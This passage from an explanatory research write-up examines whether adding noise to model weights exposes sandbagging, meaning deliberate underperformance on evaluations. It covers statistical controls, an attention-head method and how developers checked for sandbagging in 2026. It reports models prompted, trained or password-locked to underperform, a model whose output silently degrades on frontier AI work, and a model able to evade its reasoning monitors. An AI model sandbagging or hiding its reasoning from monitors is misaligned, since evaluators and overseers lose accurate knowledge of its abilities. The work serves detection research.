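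| Sandbagging caused by a prompt | Ratio of about 2 | Survives | Reasoning returns, or talk of incentives stops | Removing the instruction |
| Sandbagging trained into the weights | Average ratio of 1.09 in one study, 3.1 and 5.0 in another | Not tested | Often nothing suspicious to begin with | Fine-tuning on one worked example |

The size of a gain doesn't reliably show its cause, because several innocent causes can produce gains as large as those typical of sandbagging models, or larger. Retesting on new questions removes gains due to luck but few others. Formatting problems, loops and refusals are easier to check for because an evaluator can count them in the transcripts.

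Suppressed abilities, shortcuts that override a right answer, and trained sandbagging are the hardest causes to tell apart. In all three cases, the original model can give a complete, correctly formatted wrong answer, while the copy with added noise can give a right one.

### What a ratio above 1.10 is worth

By a rough calculation using the earlier bell curves, about 48% of the sandbagging cases and 21% of the honest ones in the UK AI Security Institute's test have a ratio above 1.10.

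Suppose that before the test, the evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is sandbagging. By Bayes' rule, a ratio above 1.10 raises this to

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.48}{0.05 \times 0.48 + 0.95 \times 0.21} \approx 0.11$$

Of 1,000 such models, 50 would be sandbagging, and the test would flag 24 of them along with about 200 honest ones. A ratio below 1.10 is even less informative, because it lowers the probability of sandbagging only from 5% to about 3%.

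The result depends heavily on the starting probability and the cutoff:

| Probability before the test | After a ratio above 1.10 | After a ratio above 1.20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 5% | 11% | 37% |
| 20% | 37% | 73% |
| 50% | 70% | 92% |

The last column is less reliable because it depends on how often honest models have unusually large gains, which a bell curve may get wrong. The exponential curves tried earlier would raise the 11% to 20% and the 37% to 55%. But an exponential curve with the honest average would have a spread of only 0.038, half of what Taylor and colleagues measured, so it probably undercounts large honest gains.

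The starting probability of underperformance also varies with the task. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes a case from June 2026 in which the developer itself announced the underperformance. According to the system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable, the model's behaviour would silently get worse if a classifier on top of the model detected that someone was using it for frontier AI development. Anyone who had read the card would start with a high probability of underperformance on such work. A noise test might still find nothing, because adding noise to the model's weights doesn't switch off a separate classifier.

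### What a ratio of 2 is worth

The bell curves can't be used to interpret a ratio of 2. That ratio lies almost eight standard deviations above the sandbagging average and more than twelve above the honest one, so the formula would give sandbagging a probability close to 1. That result would depend entirely on the far tails of the two curves, which nobody has measured.

Counting cases is safer. Among the 21 combinations of model and exam in which Tice and colleagues prompted a model to fail, seven had a ratio of at least 2. None of their 24 honest ratios came close, but with so few cases the true rate for honest models could be as high as 12%. Starting from 5% again, and assuming that a third of sandbagging models reach a ratio of 2, the probability of sandbagging becomes:

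| Share of honest models that reach a ratio of 2 | Probability of sandbagging |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 1% | 64% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 12% | 13% |

A ratio of 2 is therefore strong evidence only if honest models almost never produce one. They can produce one when the evaluator doesn't retest the best copy, as with the Countdown puzzle in Cendra and colleagues' experiments, or when the baseline is close to zero. Ruling out these causes makes the ratio stronger evidence, which corresponds to a higher row in the table.

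The assumption about sandbagging models is also generous, because most of the evidence for large ratios comes from prompted models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* includes noise as a comparison for another method. The researchers tuned the noise on 400 MMLU questions, tested it on other questions and averaged five trials, so these gains don't come from picking the luckiest score. The accuracies of models prompted to fail, in percent and with the ratio in brackets, were:

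| Model | MMLU | WMDP | School science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 → 56.5 (2.1) | 30.3 → 49.0 (1.6) | 17.8 → 74.7 (4.2) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5 → 40.7 (2.5) | 14.5 → 24.7 (1.7) | 6.5 → 30.3 (4.7) |
| Mistral-24B | 24.3 → 33.0 (1.4) | 24.8 → 33.1 (1.3) | 16.5 → 45.5 (2.8) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3 → 45.9 (0.97) | 48.8 → 42.4 (0.87) | 47.5 → 53.3 (1.1) |

Five of the 12 ratios are above 2, but the largest is one of the least convincing. Llama's 30.3% on school science is only about five points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The standard deviation across the five trials was 30 points, so noise probably restored much of the ability in some trials and almost none in others. For GPT-OSS-20B, noise lowered the score on two of the three exams. Fine-tuning showed that the model could do better on both, so an evaluator relying on noise would have missed that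 ability.

Noise did much worse on two password-locked Mistral models in the same study, with each scoring about 16%. Five worked examples in the prompt raised their scores to 58% and 51%.

Prompted models probably have large ratios partly because a prompt can push the score very low without changing the weights. The sandbagging models in the auditing game hid less. Even if noise had restored everything that Cedar and Oak were hiding, the highest ratio would have been 1.87, for Cedar on the hacking challenges. A low baseline may also explain why the two locked models in the first noise study had ratios above 2.

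This limits how useful a ratio of 2 is in practice, because evaluators usually write the prompt themselves and already know whether it tells the model to fail. A large ratio would be more informative if the reason to fail were somewhere in the files or web pages an agent reads during a task. Mistral Large found such a reason in the developer's note, and its ratio was 1.5.

### Controls for luck, grading and missing answers

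Suppose a model scores 50% on an exam, and the best of several hundred noised copies scores 65%. The evaluator should first rule out the selection effect by saving that copy's seed and noise level and retesting it alongside the original on new questions.

The retest needs enough questions to distinguish a gain from chance. If noise switches a fifth of the answers between right and wrong, the measured gain on $n$ questions has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.2/n}$. For a gain of ten points to equal three standard errors, the retest needs about 180 questions, and for a gain of five points it needs about 720.

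Suppose the original gets 200 of 400 new questions right and the copy gets 248, gaining 68 correct answers and losing 20. The $z$ from earlier is then $48/\sqrt{88} \approx 5.1$, so luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

Next, the evaluator should mark both sets of answers again with a lenient grader and read a sample by hand, to rule out formatting as the cause. The evaluator can also compare balanced accuracy and rotate the answer options, in case the copy names a common class or letter more often. In the example, suppose the lenient grader accepts 22 of the original's 68 answers that were first marked wrong.

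The evaluator can then sort the other 46 by what the original model did. Suppose it refused or said it didn't know on eight, and ran out of tokens on 14. That leaves 24 complete wrong answers that became right. If all 20 losses were complete right answers that became wrong, $z$ is now $4/\sqrt{44} \approx 0.6$. The copy scored 12 points higher on new questions, but there is no good evidence that noise revealed anything in the answers the original model completed.

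If 60 of the 68 had been complete wrong answers, $z$ would be 4.5. The evaluator would then have a real gain that neither the grader nor missing answers could explain.

### Sampling, better prompts and honest models

Sampling from the original model at a moderate temperature tests whether greedy decoding caused its lower score. If its sampled answers are as good on average as the noised copy's, the gain could come from escaping loops or from avoiding any other problem that greedy decoding causes.

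A better prompt tests for under-elicitation, but the result is harder to interpret because a better prompt can also restore a sandbagging model's score. In the attention-head study, the researchers prompted Qwen3-32B to fail, then began its reply with a short phrase committing it to give the correct answer. Its MMLU score rose from 27% to 68%, a larger gain than noise produced. So a gain from a better prompt shows that the ability can be brought out without noise, but not that the model is honest.

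Taylor and colleagues found the same problem when they compared a range of prompts after the auditing game. On average, the prompts helped about as much on tasks where a model was sandbagging as on tasks where it wasn't. A prompt to act as deceptive saboteurs lowered the sandbagging models' scores less than the honest models'. This difference might have helped identify sandbagging, but the sandbagging models also started with lower scores, which had less room to fall.

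A prompt also produced a false positive during the game. The investigators showed the honest model Maple a transcript of a successful tic-tac-toe game, and its success rate rose from 5% to 48%. The transcript had helped Maple call the tic-tac-toe tools correctly, and Maple could also win by copying the moves, but the investigators took the gain as strong evidence of sandbagging.

Prompts did separate the two groups when the researchers compared each model's gain with that of the model it came from. Sandbagging models generally gained more than their originals. But an auditor would rarely have an original that is equally capable and known to be honest.

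Running an honest model with a similar baseline through the same noise sweep is more practical. It shows how large a ratio luck and a low baseline can produce on that exam, which a strong honest model can't show. But of two models that score 40%, one may be able to answer only 40% of the questions, while the other could answer 70% if it didn't have a bad prompt. Noise can uncover much more ability in the second model, so using a single honest model can make the test look safer than it is.

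It would be better to test many honest models, including some damaged by unrelated fine-tuning. For a positive result to raise the probability of sandbagging from 5% to 50%, the test must flag sandbagging models 19 times as often as honest ones. If it catches 48% of sandbagging models, it can flag at most 2.5% of honest ones. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, the evaluator would have to test about 120 honest models and get no false positives.

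### Changing the incentive

Changing the stated incentive is the only one of these controls that directly tests whether the model does worse when it has a reason to fail. The evaluator gives the model the same questions with a warning that high scores will be punished, a warning that low scores will be punished, and a neutral note of the same length. If the model does worse only when warned against high scores, and noise closes most of that gap, sandbagging is a good explanation. The neutral note helps rule out distraction by the extra text.

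*Propensities Please* gives the model harmless data-analysis questions but describes them as a test of its ability to falsify research results. In one version, the prompt says that the model has already answered ten questions correctly, and that models with more than ten correct answers undergo a procedure that removes this ability. Because the questions are harmless, ordinary refusals are less likely to confound the result.

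A drop in the score shows that the model is willing to sandbag when it believes the penalty is real, but not that it sandbagged on the original exam. An unchanged score is weak evidence of honesty, because a model that doubts the penalty has no reason to fail on purpose. A password-locked model's score probably wouldn't change either, because whether it underperforms depends on the password, not on any reward.

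### What the controls leave open

In the auditing game, noise raised the BIG-Bench Hard scores of both Cedar, which was sandbagging, and Oak, which had lost some of its ability by accident. Nobody has run the full set of controls on these models, but the results would probably look alike, so the cause of each gain could remain unexplained. Neither model openly refuses, and there is no known reason a note in the prompt would affect either one. Fine-tuning on one example raised both scores. The password would distinguish the two models, but the evaluator doesn't have it.

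Suppose the controls explain 80% of the ratios above 1.10 from honest models and none of those from sandbagging models. If a ratio above 1.10 remains unexplained, the probability of sandbagging is about 38%, up from 11% without controls. If the controls also wrongly explain away a third of the sandbagging cases, the probability is 29%. These shares are guesses, but they show that even with good controls, an innocent explanation may remain more likely than sandbagging.

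Evidence from inside the model could help, but so far it has been unreliable. After the game, Taylor and colleagues trained probes to recognise prompted sandbagging. Cedar's probe scores were higher when it was locked than when unlocked, but Oak's did not differ. Asking models whether they are sandbagging has also had mixed results. Unlike the Llama models that falsely confessed in *Did you lie?*, Gemma 3 27B and two GPT-OSS models correctly denied sandbagging on all 11 questions.

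### Switching off chosen attention heads

The attention-head study looks for changes that sandbagging causes inside a model. The researchers record the output of every attention head on 400 questions, once with an honest prompt and once with a prompt to fail. They link pairs of heads whose outputs vary together, keep the strongest quarter of the links, and group the heads into communities whose members are closely linked under the honest prompt.

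When the prompt told the models to fail, the attention heads had fewer links within their own communities. This measure fell by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points across four models and four ways of finding communities, while rewording the honest prompt changed it by at most 0.24. On two of the models, prompts to refuse or to answer at random changed it by no more than 0.21 points. This suggests that the pattern is specific to trying to fail, a kind of distinction that researchers can't make by adding noise.

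When Mistral-24B had been told to fail, switching off the heads that had lost the most links raised its score on the full set of 13,228 MMLU test questions by 12 to 18 points, depending on how similarity between heads was measured. Switching off random heads in the same layers lowered the score by 0.8 points. With the honest prompt, switching off the chosen heads lowered the score by at most 0.25 points.

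These results look better than those for noise, but they don't establish a false-positive rate. Across the 16 combinations of model and community method, the researchers give only the largest fall in honest accuracy, 1.25 points. They don't report whether any honest models gained, and they didn't run the noise comparison with honest prompts. Their honest condition was also easy, because it asked capable models for correct answers on familiar exams. An honest model with a suppressed ability would be a harder test.

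The method also needs examples of honest and sandbagging behaviour to compare, and an evaluator doesn't know which is which. To stand in for honest behaviour in the locked models, the researchers used replies that began with a phrase committing the model to answer correctly. An under-elicited model might also answer better after such a phrase, and its heads might show a similar contrast.

### What evaluators used in 2026

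Noise tests do not appear to have become part of routine evaluations. Tice and colleagues built their method into Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, so evaluators with access to a model's weights could use it. The checks that developers described publicly in 2026 rely mostly on reading transcripts and monitoring the model's reasoning.

According to the web summary *Sandbagging*, for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had another Claude model grade 1,000 transcripts for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. Of these, 597 were biology transcripts from a version of the model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. That is a sensible control for refusals, but a grader can miss a wrong answer that looks like an honest mistake.

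Some checks look inside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on possible sandbagging and another on inhibiting the model's internal representations of being evaluated. Like a noise test, inhibition disturbs the model to see how its behaviour changes, but it targets a particular representation. An Anthropic risk report also lists sabotage evaluations, exercises with deliberately misaligned models, and exploratory work on the models' internals.

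Relying on models' written reasoning is becoming riskier. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading that reasoning. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform in evaluations without being caught.

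OpenAI wrote in its system card that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it", according to Transformer, a publication about AI. Transformer also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, saying he is very worried that Astra is sandbagging on safety-related tasks. A noise test wouldn't settle whether Astra is sandbagging, but it has the advantage that a higher score doesn't depend on what the model writes about its motives.

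### A warning signal or full elicitation

Tice and colleagues recommend noise as one of several layers of defence, especially when there are no good demonstrations for fine-tuning. They treat a dramatic gain as a sign of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues would instead bring out each model's full ability first, whatever the reason for its underperformance.

Full elicitation is the better default when the question is how dangerous a model could be. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, a cutoff of 1.10 would miss 26 of the 50 sandbagging models. An evaluator who investigated only the flagged models would leave those 26 models' scores too low. Eliciting every model doesn't depend on that cutoff.

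Training on one example and testing a few saved versions could also take less computing than a noise sweep of about 500 runs, so using noise to decide which models to fine-tune could take more computing than fine-tuning them all.

The case for noise is stronger when demonstrations are missing or when a model might behave well only during training. Adding noise doesn't reward any behaviour, so there is no training process in which the model could pretend to cooperate. Noise may still fail to disrupt the sandbagging, as it did with GPT-OSS-20B.

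The cause of a gain still matters for decisions about more than a single score, such as whether to trust the model's other safety tests. Taylor and colleagues also want better detection methods to check that elicitation is working.

Noise could help with that check. After fine-tuning a model, the evaluator can make noisy copies of it and retest the best one on new questions. If that copy still scores clearly higher than the fine-tuned model, and the evaluator has ruled out the grader and missing answers as causes, the fine-tuning has probably left some ability unused. The evaluator should then raise the estimate of what the model can do, even if the cause is still unknown.
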